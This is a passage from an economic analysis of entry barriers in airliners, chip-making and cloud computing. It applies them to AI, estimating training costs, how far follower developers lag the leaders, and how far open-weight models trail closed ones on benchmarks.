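Because of this forgetting, a firm that builds q planes a month will settle at an experience of q/0.04, or 25 months' output, however long it has been in business. Boeing therefore gets a large advantage from its current volume but almost none from the planes it built in the 1970s. On these estimates, a firm that builds four times as many planes as its rival needs only 42% as much labour for each (4^(−0.63)). An entrant can catch up if it reaches the leaders' scale, but until then it has to sell expensive early planes at the market price. Lockheed never got past this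 stage with the L-1011. McDonnell Douglas was selling a very similar plane, the DC-10, and the L-1011's price rarely covered even the cost of building one more. Lockheed lost several billion dollars. The exact rates come from a single programme in a turbulent decade, so they may not hold for other aircraft.

Airlines also save money by staying with the manufacturer they already use, because pilots and mechanics can move between planes of one family with little retraining, and the planes share spare parts. The Commission concluded that these savings often led airlines to buy from the family they already flew even if a competing plane was cheaper. In 1996 and 1997, Boeing also agreed with American, Delta and Continental to be their only supplier for 20 years. The Commission estimated that these deals covered 13% of aircraft orders still open worldwide. It approved the merger only after Boeing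 promised not to enforce the exclusivity.

Airbus is the only late entrant to reach the top of the aircraft industry, and it needed a long time and a lot of public money to do so. After more than 25 years, it had only 14% of the Western-built fleet. Business Standard reported in 1997 that Airbus had taken 27 years to build its range of aircraft and still had nothing to compete with Boeing's 747.

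The public money came mainly as **launch aid**. European governments lent Airbus's member companies part of the cost of developing each new plane, and the companies repaid the loans out of sales. If a plane sold badly, the governments bore much of the loss. Launch aid reduced the sunk cost that Airbus had at risk without making the aircraft cheaper to develop. The European side replied that American military contracts subsidised Boeing in much the same way. Benkard points out that this argument depends partly on whether experience with military aircraft carries over to civil ones, and the L-1011 results suggest that little of it does.

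State support continued after Airbus was established. The United States and the European Union took each other to the World Trade Organization in 2004. According to Blenkinsop of Reuters, the WTO eventually authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods and European tariffs on $4 billion of American ones. Both sides suspended the tariffs in 2021, and the US announcement included shared principles for financing new aircraft (USTR, 2021). The truce is now in doubt. Rogelberg (2026) reported on a record $3.4 billion loan to Airbus from the EU's lending arm, and in October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the EU had disclosed too little about it (Lawder and Shepardson, 2026).

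Bombardier, a Canadian maker of regional and business jets, had some state support but much less. It cleared the technical barrier to entry but didn't become a third supplier. In 2008 it launched the C Series, a jet with 100 to 150 seats. Airlines liked the plane, which used noticeably less fuel than older ones of its size, and Delta ordered 75 in 2016. But development had cost billions more than planned, and the province of Quebec had already put in $1 billion to keep the programme going. Boeing then accused Bombardier of selling to Delta below cost, and the US Commerce Department proposed duties of about 300%. In October 2017 Bombardier agreed to give Airbus majority control of the programme for no cash. A US trade tribunal didn't reject the duties until three months later. The plane is now the Airbus A220, and Airbus (2026) counted 49 orders for it in 2025.

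China's state-owned COMAC has stronger backing. Its C919 competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737, and the three largest Chinese airlines have each ordered 100. COMAC delivered the first C919 in December 2022 and had delivered 43 by the end of September 2026, 11 of them that year, according to Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, Airbus delivered 547 aircraft, according to CAPA's *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries*, and Boeing delivered 475, according to Orient Aviation's *Boeing reports 161 deliveries for three months to September 30* (2026). Airbus delivers as many aircraft in about three weeks as COMAC has delivered C919s since 2022.

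COMAC delivered 15 C919s in 2025, after reportedly cutting its target from 75 to 25 (Chen, *C919 Deliveries Fall Short Despite Reported Cuts To Production Target*). For 2026 it aimed to produce about 28, according to the South China Morning Post, while its customers were hoping for 33 (Chen, *China's Airlines Expect 33 Comac C919 Deliveries In 2026*).

Foreign suppliers are one reason for the delays. Travel Extra's *COMAC slashes C919 delivery target by two thirds* counts 48 American, 26 European and 14 Chinese suppliers of parts for the plane. The engines come from a Franco-American company, and the United States stopped their export for some weeks in 2025. According to CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, Chinese parts would protect COMAC from foreign governments but could make it harder to win the confidence of airlines abroad. Certification also limits sales.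 Reuters' *China's COMAC falls behind on C919 aircraft delivery targets, filings show* reported in 2025 that the main Western regulators had not approved the C919 and that its only foreign customers were one airline in Brunei and one in Cambodia.

Weak demand can't explain why there is no third large manufacturer. At the end of 2025 Airbus had 8,754 aircraft on order and had delivered 793 that year, so at that rate it would take about 11 years to clear its order book. This backlog is a very large opportunity for a competitor, but neither a good design nor a determined government has yet been enough to take advantage of it.

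### Chip-making

A chip plant prints billions of tiny switches, called transistors, on discs of silicon. The industry labels each generation of the manufacturing process in nanometres (7, 5, 3, 2). Newer generations have smaller numbers and fit more transistors in the same area, but the numbers no longer match any actual measurement.

In the early 2000s, roughly 25 companies could make the most advanced processors of the day. By about 2010 there were around ten, and since 2018 there have been three: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. The market for chips grew enormously over the same period, but the cost of competing also grew. A leading plant cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s and costs $20 billion or more now, and a new generation of manufacturing technology arrives every two or three years.

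GlobalFoundries was the last to drop out. It was formerly the manufacturing arm of the processor company AMD, and had a rich owner in Abu Dhabi's state investment fund. In August 2018 it halted work on its 7-nanometre process, which was close to production, because management thought too few customers would use it to justify spending billions more. AMD moved its advanced chips to TSMC. GlobalFoundries kept making older kinds of chips for phones and cars, and has made good profits in some years since. This type of exit is important for AI because a company can leave the frontier but stay in the industry, so counting the industry's firms will not reveal the exit.

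The supply of chip-making equipment is even more concentrated than the ownership of plants. Printing the smallest features requires extreme-ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes machines that can do it. Each costs around $200 million, and the newest version costs nearly twice that. ASML spent about two decades developing the technology, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in the company and helped pay for the research. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, never brought such a machine to market. A newcomer to chip-making therefore can't avoid relying on ASML, however much it spends.

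In a new chip-making process, many of the chips on each disc are faulty, and the share that work (the yield) rises as engineers find the causes. Benkard distinguishes this learning, in which engineers keep adjusting the process, from that of aircraft workers, who get faster by repeating a task. The economists Irwin and Klenow, who studied memory chips in 1994, found that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of output. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one, and it learned as easily from foreign firms as from domestic ones. But little of what firms learned carried over from one generation of memory chip to the next, which gave newcomers a chance each time a new generation arrived.

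Chip customers find it hard to switch manufacturers because engineers design a chip for one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the work. Large customers also run long tests before they trust a new plant with an important product, although chips don't need government airworthiness certification as aircraft do.

Governments have paid for most of the serious attempts to enter these industries. TSMC, the most successful state-backed entrant in any of the three, got about half of its initial capital from the Taiwanese government when it started in 1987. Even an incumbent may now need help. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025.

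SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, started in 2000 and has received large investments from Chinese state funds. Export rules prevent it from buying ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. In 2023, analysts took apart a new Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, about five years after TSMC had begun mass production at that level. SMIC had made it using older machines that print a single layer in several passes, which is slower and produces more faulty chips. With money and engineering, SMIC reached a level that many had thought impossible without the newer machines, but at a higher cost.

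Rapidus is a purer test of whether money can replace experience. Eight large Japanese companies founded it in 2022, and it plans to start with 2-nanometre chips, using IBM technology, without having mass-produced any earlier generation. By 2025, the Japanese government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion (more than $11 billion). Rapidus showed working test transistors in July 2025 and aims to begin mass production in 2027. The transistors show that the technology works, but whether Rapidus can sell chips at a competitive price will depend on its yield in mass production.

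### How separating design from manufacture let more firms in

While the number of leading manufacturers fell from about 25 to three, the number of companies that design chips grew. TSMC made this possible by manufacturing only other companies' designs. Until the 1980s, most companies that wanted to sell an advanced chip built a plant to make it. Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom never built one, and Apple, Google and Amazon later began designing chips without building plants. TSMC now has more than 500 customers.

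By one often-quoted estimate, designing a complex 5-nanometre chip costs about $500 million, compared with $20 billion for a plant. Under the square-root rule of the free-entry model, an entry cost 40 times lower leaves room for about six times as many firms. The plant still costs $20 billion, but that cost is spread across hundreds of designs.

Easier entry brought many firms into chip design, but one firm came to dominate AI chips. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the market in 2023 for graphics processors, the chips that most AI developers use. A competitor can have its chip made in the same factory as Nvidia's, but programmers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips and are reluctant to start again.

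AI has already separated in a similar way, since OpenAI and Anthropic built their models largely in data centres that other companies own. It may separate further if a few companies pretrain large models and publish the weights, because many others can then add their own reinforcement learning and sell the result, much as chip designers share TSMC's plants. But AI differs from chip-making in two important ways. TSMC promised its customers not to compete with them, whereas Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computers to AI developers and also build their own models. TSMC also charges for every silicon wafer, so each new designer helps to pay for the next plant, while a company that downloads an open model often pays its developer nothing. Thousands of such companies could exist without helping to pay for the next model, so the arrangement lasts only as long as somebody has another reason to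 fund it.

### Cloud computing

Cloud companies rent out computers in their data centres, along with databases, security tools and hundreds of other services. Amazon started the modern business in 2006, and Google and Microsoft followed within four years. Several large companies tried to join them and gave up. HP closed its public cloud in 2016, and Verizon and VMware sold theirs in 2017.

The OECD puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 74% of the global cloud market in 2023. Synergy Research Group put Amazon at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13% in the third quarter of 2025, or 62% together, but it uses a different definition, so the two totals don't show that the leaders' share fell by 12 points. On Synergy's figures, Amazon has lost a few points since 2022 and Google has gained, so the three leaders seem more likely to change places than to be displaced by another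 company.

A cloud company can start with one data centre, or even a rented room in somebody else's, and add more as customers arrive, whereas an airliner or a chip plant cannot be built gradually. Keeping up with the leading cloud companies is expensive, however. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 came to $660 billion. A company that leaves the market can recover some of this money by selling its buildings and newer chips. Experience helps in running large data centres reliably, but it matters less than in aircraft or chips. Governments have acted more as customers than as investors, and some government customers, such as defence ministries, require security approvals that take a new provider a long time to get.

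The main barrier in cloud computing is the difficulty of switching providers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took between 30% and 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. It identified three causes of the low switching rate: providers charge customers for moving data out, customers have to rewrite software because services differ, and Microsoft charges more for products such as Windows Server when a customer runs them on a competitor's cloud.

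Exit fees are probably the smallest of these obstacles for a customer that wants to leave completely, though they have attracted the most attention. At list prices of roughly 5 to 9 cents per gigabyte, moving a million gigabytes costs between $50,000 and $90,000, which is small next to the cost of rewriting a large company's software and retraining its staff. All three leading providers stopped charging departing customers in early 2024. The fees matter more to a customer that wants to use two clouds together, because it pays them every time data moves between the two. They may therefore most hurt a new provider that hopes to start by winning a small part of a customer's business.

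Demand for AI then let newcomers into cloud computing without facing most of these barriers. CoreWeave began in 2017 by mining cryptocurrency with graphics processors, and later rented its processors to AI companies. Its revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024. AI developers wanted very large numbers of the same chip in one place, and their engineers could manage without the hundreds of other services that Amazon sells. Amazon, Microsoft and Google couldn't supply enough chips. Nvidia, which sold CoreWeave its chips and owned some of its shares, had an obvious interest in finding other customers because all three were designing their own chips.

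Oracle entered cloud computing the same way. It had sold databases to large companies for decades but had only about 3% of the cloud market. In 2025 it signed a contract, reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, to supply OpenAI with computing power.

These newcomers depend heavily on a few customers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and CoreWeave had borrowed billions of dollars against its chips and contracts. CoreWeave was able to enter the market because chips were scarce, so a surplus could reverse its gains. The OECD also expects high energy prices and tighter credit to favour the large companies that own their infrastructure. Still, in 2021 the three leaders' position would have seemed nearly as secure as Boeing's and Airbus's, and CoreWeave's entry shows that a new kind of demand can open such a market even while the old barriers remain.

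### Which barriers carry over to AI

A trained AI model is a file, so it is much easier to copy than an airliner or a chip plant. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable computers gets exactly the original's performance from the first day. If Airbus published every drawing of the A320, a new manufacturer would still have to build factories, train workers, find suppliers and satisfy regulators, and its first planes would take several times as much labour to build as Airbus's. Even when Lockheed changed the length of one of its own planes, only 70% of its experience carried over.

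An open model removes the barrier to having a model of that quality, but it helps much less with building a better one. The file doesn't contain the training data, the failed experiments or the judgement of the people who ran them, which are the closest thing in AI to Lockheed's experience. They probably fade in a similar way when staff leave, although code and written records preserve some of them. An open model gives a newcomer a much better starting point than the C919's engineers had, but still leaves it behind the leaders.

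Anyone who copies a model still needs computers to run it. A model with trillions of parameters needs a rack of expensive chips just to run, and serving millions of users takes whole data centres. The barriers in chip-making and cloud computing therefore affect AI directly, because every developer has to buy or rent from those industries. TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips and needs ASML's machines to make them, so nearly all developers depend on these two companies, however many developers there are.

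Switching costs look lower in AI than in the other industries. A programmer can often switch models by editing a few lines of code, and many companies use several models at once. The OECD's list of competition risks includes switching costs for chips, cloud services and applications built on AI models, but not for the models themselves. Switching could become harder as companies build AI agents into their systems. The OECD warns that security concerns may lead them to buy a model and its protection as a package, which would favour the large integrated firms.

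The three histories can't settle whether AI will concentrate. People compare AI with aircraft and chips largely because a few firms dominate those industries, and a sample chosen that way can't show how often high costs lead to concentration. Other expensive industries turned out differently. A new medicine can cost more than $1 billion to develop, yet there are dozens of large drug companies, because a cancer drug doesn't compete with one for blood pressure. In solar panels, Chinese manufacturers with state support displaced the American, German and Japanese leaders within about a decade. If AI models become as specialised as medicines, or as easy to manufacture as solar panels, the history of the aircraft industry will be a poor guide to how many developers there will be.

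We also can't determine from these cases which barrier matters most. In airliners, high costs, learning by doing, certification and switching costs are all strong barriers, so we can't see what would happen if one were missing. CoreWeave is the closest to a natural experiment, because its customers had unusually low switching costs and the market did open. But it also benefited from a chip shortage and a friendly supplier, so we can't be certain that low switching costs were the reason.

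Product cycles are also much shorter in AI than in aircraft manufacturing, which gives entrants more chances. An airliner stays in production for decades, and a manufacturer that chooses badly may wait 15 years to try again.

| Barrier | Airliners | Chip-making | Cloud computing | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | Over $10 billion for a new wide-body in 1997 | $20 billion or more for a leading plant | Small to start, tens of billions a year to lead | High for a leading model, low for adapting an open one |
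| Learning by doing | Large, but fades quickly | Large, mostly within one generation | Moderate | Partial: staff know-how fades, but a finished model keeps its abilities |
| Customer switching costs | Pilot training and spare parts | Redesigning the chip | Rewriting software, exit fees | Low for models, higher for the products built on them |
| Certification | Compulsory and slow | Customers' own tests | Security approval for some customers | Little so far, though safety rules could add it |
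| Scarce suppliers | Engines and avionics | ASML's printing machines | AI chips and electricity | Strong: the same chips and data centres |
| Need for state support | Airbus and COMAC both relied on it | TSMC, SMIC and Rapidus all relied on it | Low | Low so far: private investors and parent companies have paid for most entrants |
| Difficulty of copying the product | Very high | Very high | High for data centres, lower for software | None once the weights are public |

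## Cost records: leading gets dearer while following gets cheaper

News reports describe the cost of AI both as rising several-fold a year and as falling even faster. Both can be right because they refer to different quantities. The cost of the largest training run and the size of a whole research budget determine who can lead, while the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability determines who can follow. People often mistake the price customers pay to use a model of that level for the cost of training it.

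### What it costs to lead

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by only 49% a year since 2023, so training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. In 2024 Epoch AI had found that training costs were growing more slowly, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if that trend continued.

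Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so researchers work it out from the compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Grok 4 was the largest training run that Epoch AI had on record in July 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and training achieves 30% of that speed (the utilisation), the run takes 470 million chip-hours. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $940 million. The ranges that Denain and Wu consider plausible, 15% to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for rent, give costs from $600 million to $2.8 billion.

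Owning chips is cheaper than renting them, and Epoch AI's estimates count only energy and the share of the hardware's useful life that the run used. On that basis, the most expensive run on record cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to a chart that the writer Poleg maintains from Epoch's data. Tenfold growth since March 2023 means that costs only doubled each year, whereas growth of 3.5-fold a year would have raised them about 65-fold. Either growth has slowed or companies have kept their largest runs private. Secrecy probably explains much of the gap, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and it would be surprising if nobody had trained anything larger in the following year.

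Chip supply also limits how many developers can lead. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while that of the largest training runs is growing 5-fold. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of the world's AI compute would double every year, and the maximum number of developers able to match it would halve. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers at present, so that share has room to grow, but it can't keep doubling for long.

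### The rest of the research budget

The final training run follows a long series of experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about 10% went on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over about a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, of which final runs accounted for 23% and 12% respectively. At those shares, a company whose released models cost $1 billion to train in a year spends between $4 billion and $10 billion on research compute. It also has to pay its researchers. Epoch AI's 2024 study put research staff at 29% to 49% of the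 cost of developing leading models such as GPT-4.

DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for its V3 model covers only the final training run. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure is believable for that run, because performing V3's roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that many hours implies a utilisation of about 22% for the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used, well within Denain and Wu's range. But it excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments. It also counts only two months' rent for the chips, which is much less than their purchase price. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the other three companies, the compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, which covers only the further work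 that turned V3 into a reasoning model.

Even the higher figure is tiny by OpenAI's standards, so DeepSeek really was efficient. But a newcomer trying to repeat V3 with $5.6 million would have run out of money during the experiments.

### Who pays

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Large technology companies build most of this capacity and rent much of it to AI developers. In *AI's compute wars* (April 2026), Axios expected the largest cloud companies to spend nearly $700 billion that year, including leases and power contracts for future capacity. Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. In June, it calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They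 would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

The laboratories' bills are growing fast too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers as well as research, but a company at the frontier has to pay for both.

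Revenue did not cover these costs in 2025. Even in an optimistic projection from The Information, cited by Epoch AI, Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion. Laboratories have covered the shortfall mainly by selling shares privately, often to the companies that supply their chips and data centres. MiniMax and Z.ai have also sold shares to the public, and Denain and Wu expected in March 2026 that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would do the same.

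Epoch AI studied Anthropic's plans and concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. That seems right for Anthropic, but it is little evidence that a twentieth developer could raise enough money. Anthropic's compute bill for that quarter was about 45 times what Z.ai had spent on research compute in a year. Investors also favor some leading developers over others. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares.

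### What it costs to follow

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls because chips get cheaper and better methods need fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two early examples. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of nearly four each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall by a factor of about three each year.

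Broader estimates give a similar rate. Goldstein and Salib cite a halving time of eight months, from a study that implies the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.8-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for only 2.1-fold a year. Multiplying either figure by the 1.49-fold yearly gain from chips gives a total fall in cost of about three- to fourfold a year. The fall may be somewhat faster now. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and compared the compute that models from different years needed to reach the same level. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them.

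The price of using a model has fallen much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. These figures cover the cost of answering questions with a finished model, not the cost of training one.

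Other ways of measuring prices give slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%, and did not fall in the last six months. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's index averages list prices per token across models of every quality. The 13-fold figure therefore describes a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one appears, and few companies do that. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but this is weak evidence because the token counts came from only one date.

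Prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition lowers the price.

Followers find it harder to earn back their training costs when model prices fall faster than those costs. If training to last year's level costs a quarter of what it did, but the price of a model of that level has fallen 13-fold, a follower has to sell about three times the volume the leader did to recover its training costs, even before it pays to run the model. Cheaper training makes it possible to follow but doesn't make it profitable, which may be why so many followers belong to companies with other income or publish their weights for reasons other than profit.

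| Quantity | Latest estimate | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars if owned, perhaps $1 billion if rented | Up about 3.5-fold |
| A leader's research compute | $5 billion (OpenAI, 2024) | Rising, but rarely disclosed |
| Training to a fixed capability | Depends on the capability | Down three- to fourfold |
| Using a model of fixed capability | $0.0004 a question for 75% on GPQA Diamond | Down 13-fold for the cheapest model, 40% on Zhu's index |

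### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the lead

Pilz and colleagues explain how capability can spread while the same companies stay in front. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips and methods both improve, so the same money buys better performance every year. This has an **access effect**: a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. It also has a **performance effect**: a developer that spends as much as before gets a better model. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had made the same distinction for methods that need less data.

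Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on each model and another spends $100 million, and the cost of building a given model falls threefold a year. After two years, the leader's original model costs $111 million to reproduce, which the smaller developer can nearly afford. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $9 billion at the start. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, and that many others will have them later.

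The lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a hundred times the budget would now add almost nothing useful. In trading and litigation, by contrast, a small advantage over an opponent can be worth a great deal. Tucker and colleagues add that the same improvement is worth more to a company with more customers. Better models could therefore widen the income gap between a leader and a follower even if the performance gap stayed the same.

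### How far behind a follower should be

These effects lead to a simple formula for the lag. Suppose the leader spends B to reach a capability for the first time, and the cost of that capability then falls g-fold a year. After t years it costs B/g^t. A follower with a fraction b of the leader's budget can afford it when B/g^t = bB, which gives

t = ln(1/b) / ln(g).

| Follower's budget | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 10 |
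|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the leader's | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2 years |

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the budget, cutting a follower's budget tenfold adds the same amount of time to its lag whether it starts with half of the leader's budget or a hundredth. Many developers could therefore be within three or four years of the frontier while very few are within six months. The training estimates above put g at three or four. Roodman and Bye's 13 would be the wrong value for g because it measures the fall in the price of use. Using it would shorten the lag for a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget to 11 months.

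The formula assumes that the follower's budget stays constant while it catches up. If both budgets grow h-fold a year, the follower reaches the old capability sooner, and the lag becomes ln(1/b) / ln(gh). With g = 4 and h = 3.5, a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's budget is about 10 months behind. If only the leader's budget grows, the lag increases by ln(h)/ln(g), or about 0.9 years, with each year's new frontier. So a follower has to more than triple its spending every year to keep the lag constant. The need to raise spending this fast is probably the greatest threat to the current followers, and it would ease if the leaders ran out of money first.

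### Do the assumptions hold?

Costs fall unevenly. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023 to the arrival of the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In Zhu's index, two months account for half of the total fall in prices. A follower may therefore make little progress for a year and then catch up suddenly, and the formula predicts only its average lag.

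The formula also assumes that leader and follower use equally good methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, and that companies such as Google build their own chips, which they can use at lower cost. If private methods double what the leader gets from each dollar, the follower's effective budget halves, which adds six months to the lag at g = 4. But a follower can skip experiments whose results have leaked or become obvious. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should then spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but its share drops to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai doesn't, so there is little sign of this saving so far.

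Efficiency gains might also appear only at large scale, in which case small developers would benefit less from waiting. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most improvements helped about equally at every size and together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The transformer, however, helped more at larger scales. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times less to reach a better one, and they extrapolate a reduction of about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. Overall, they estimate that methods have become 3,360 times more efficient at that scale since 2012, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP.

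A rough interpolation between those two totals suggests that a training run a tenth as large gets a little under half of the gain. Spread over 11 years, that makes the yearly improvement in methods about 1.9-fold instead of 2.1-fold, which adds only two months to the lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget. For the tiny run, the improvement is just 1.3-fold a year. Scale therefore matters little to a company like Moonshot but a lot to a university department. The evidence is weak, however, because none of the models in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters.

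Gundlach and colleagues raise a harder problem for the formula, which is that a follower already using transformers gains nothing more from the invention of transformers by waiting. They show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. If methods had stopped improving and only chips got cheaper, g would be 1.49 and a follower with a tenth of the budget would be almost six years behind. That is too pessimistic for recent years, because DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, far outperformed it with less than a third of the compute. Methods and data must therefore have improved at least 1.9-fold a year.

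Raschka measured a lag of about three months for Moonshot, which is much shorter than the formula suggests. Even with both budgets growing, a lag that short would require Moonshot to have about half of the leaders' budget, which is implausible when China's six leading AI firms together earn a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. The leaders' unreleased models may explain part of the difference, and benchmarks may overstate followers' capabilities. Moonshot may also have gained some capability without paying the full cost of developing it, for instance by training on the outputs of stronger models.

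## Benchmark measurements of how far open-weight models trail

To measure a lag, researchers score an open-weight model on a benchmark, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the days between the two releases. Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because the lag of the best open model grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Amazon published Ergo's weights.

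These measurements leave out developers that trail the frontier but keep their weights private. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April, almost level with the 155.3 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier.

### Estimates from different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks. In the first five months of 2026, the best open models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind on this index. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives almost the same lag, 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks each model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. At that lag, the best open model can complete tasks a little over half as long as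 the best closed model can.

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. In spring 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from six months earlier overall, and one from four months earlier on cybersecurity.

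AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a task that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

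Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was no closer to the frontier. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that, on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The shortest lags come from Artificial Analysis's general index. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models on that index, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap it has recorded.

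| Open model | Test | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General public index | 2.2 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several domains | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General public index | 3.4 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Several domains | 6 | CAISI |
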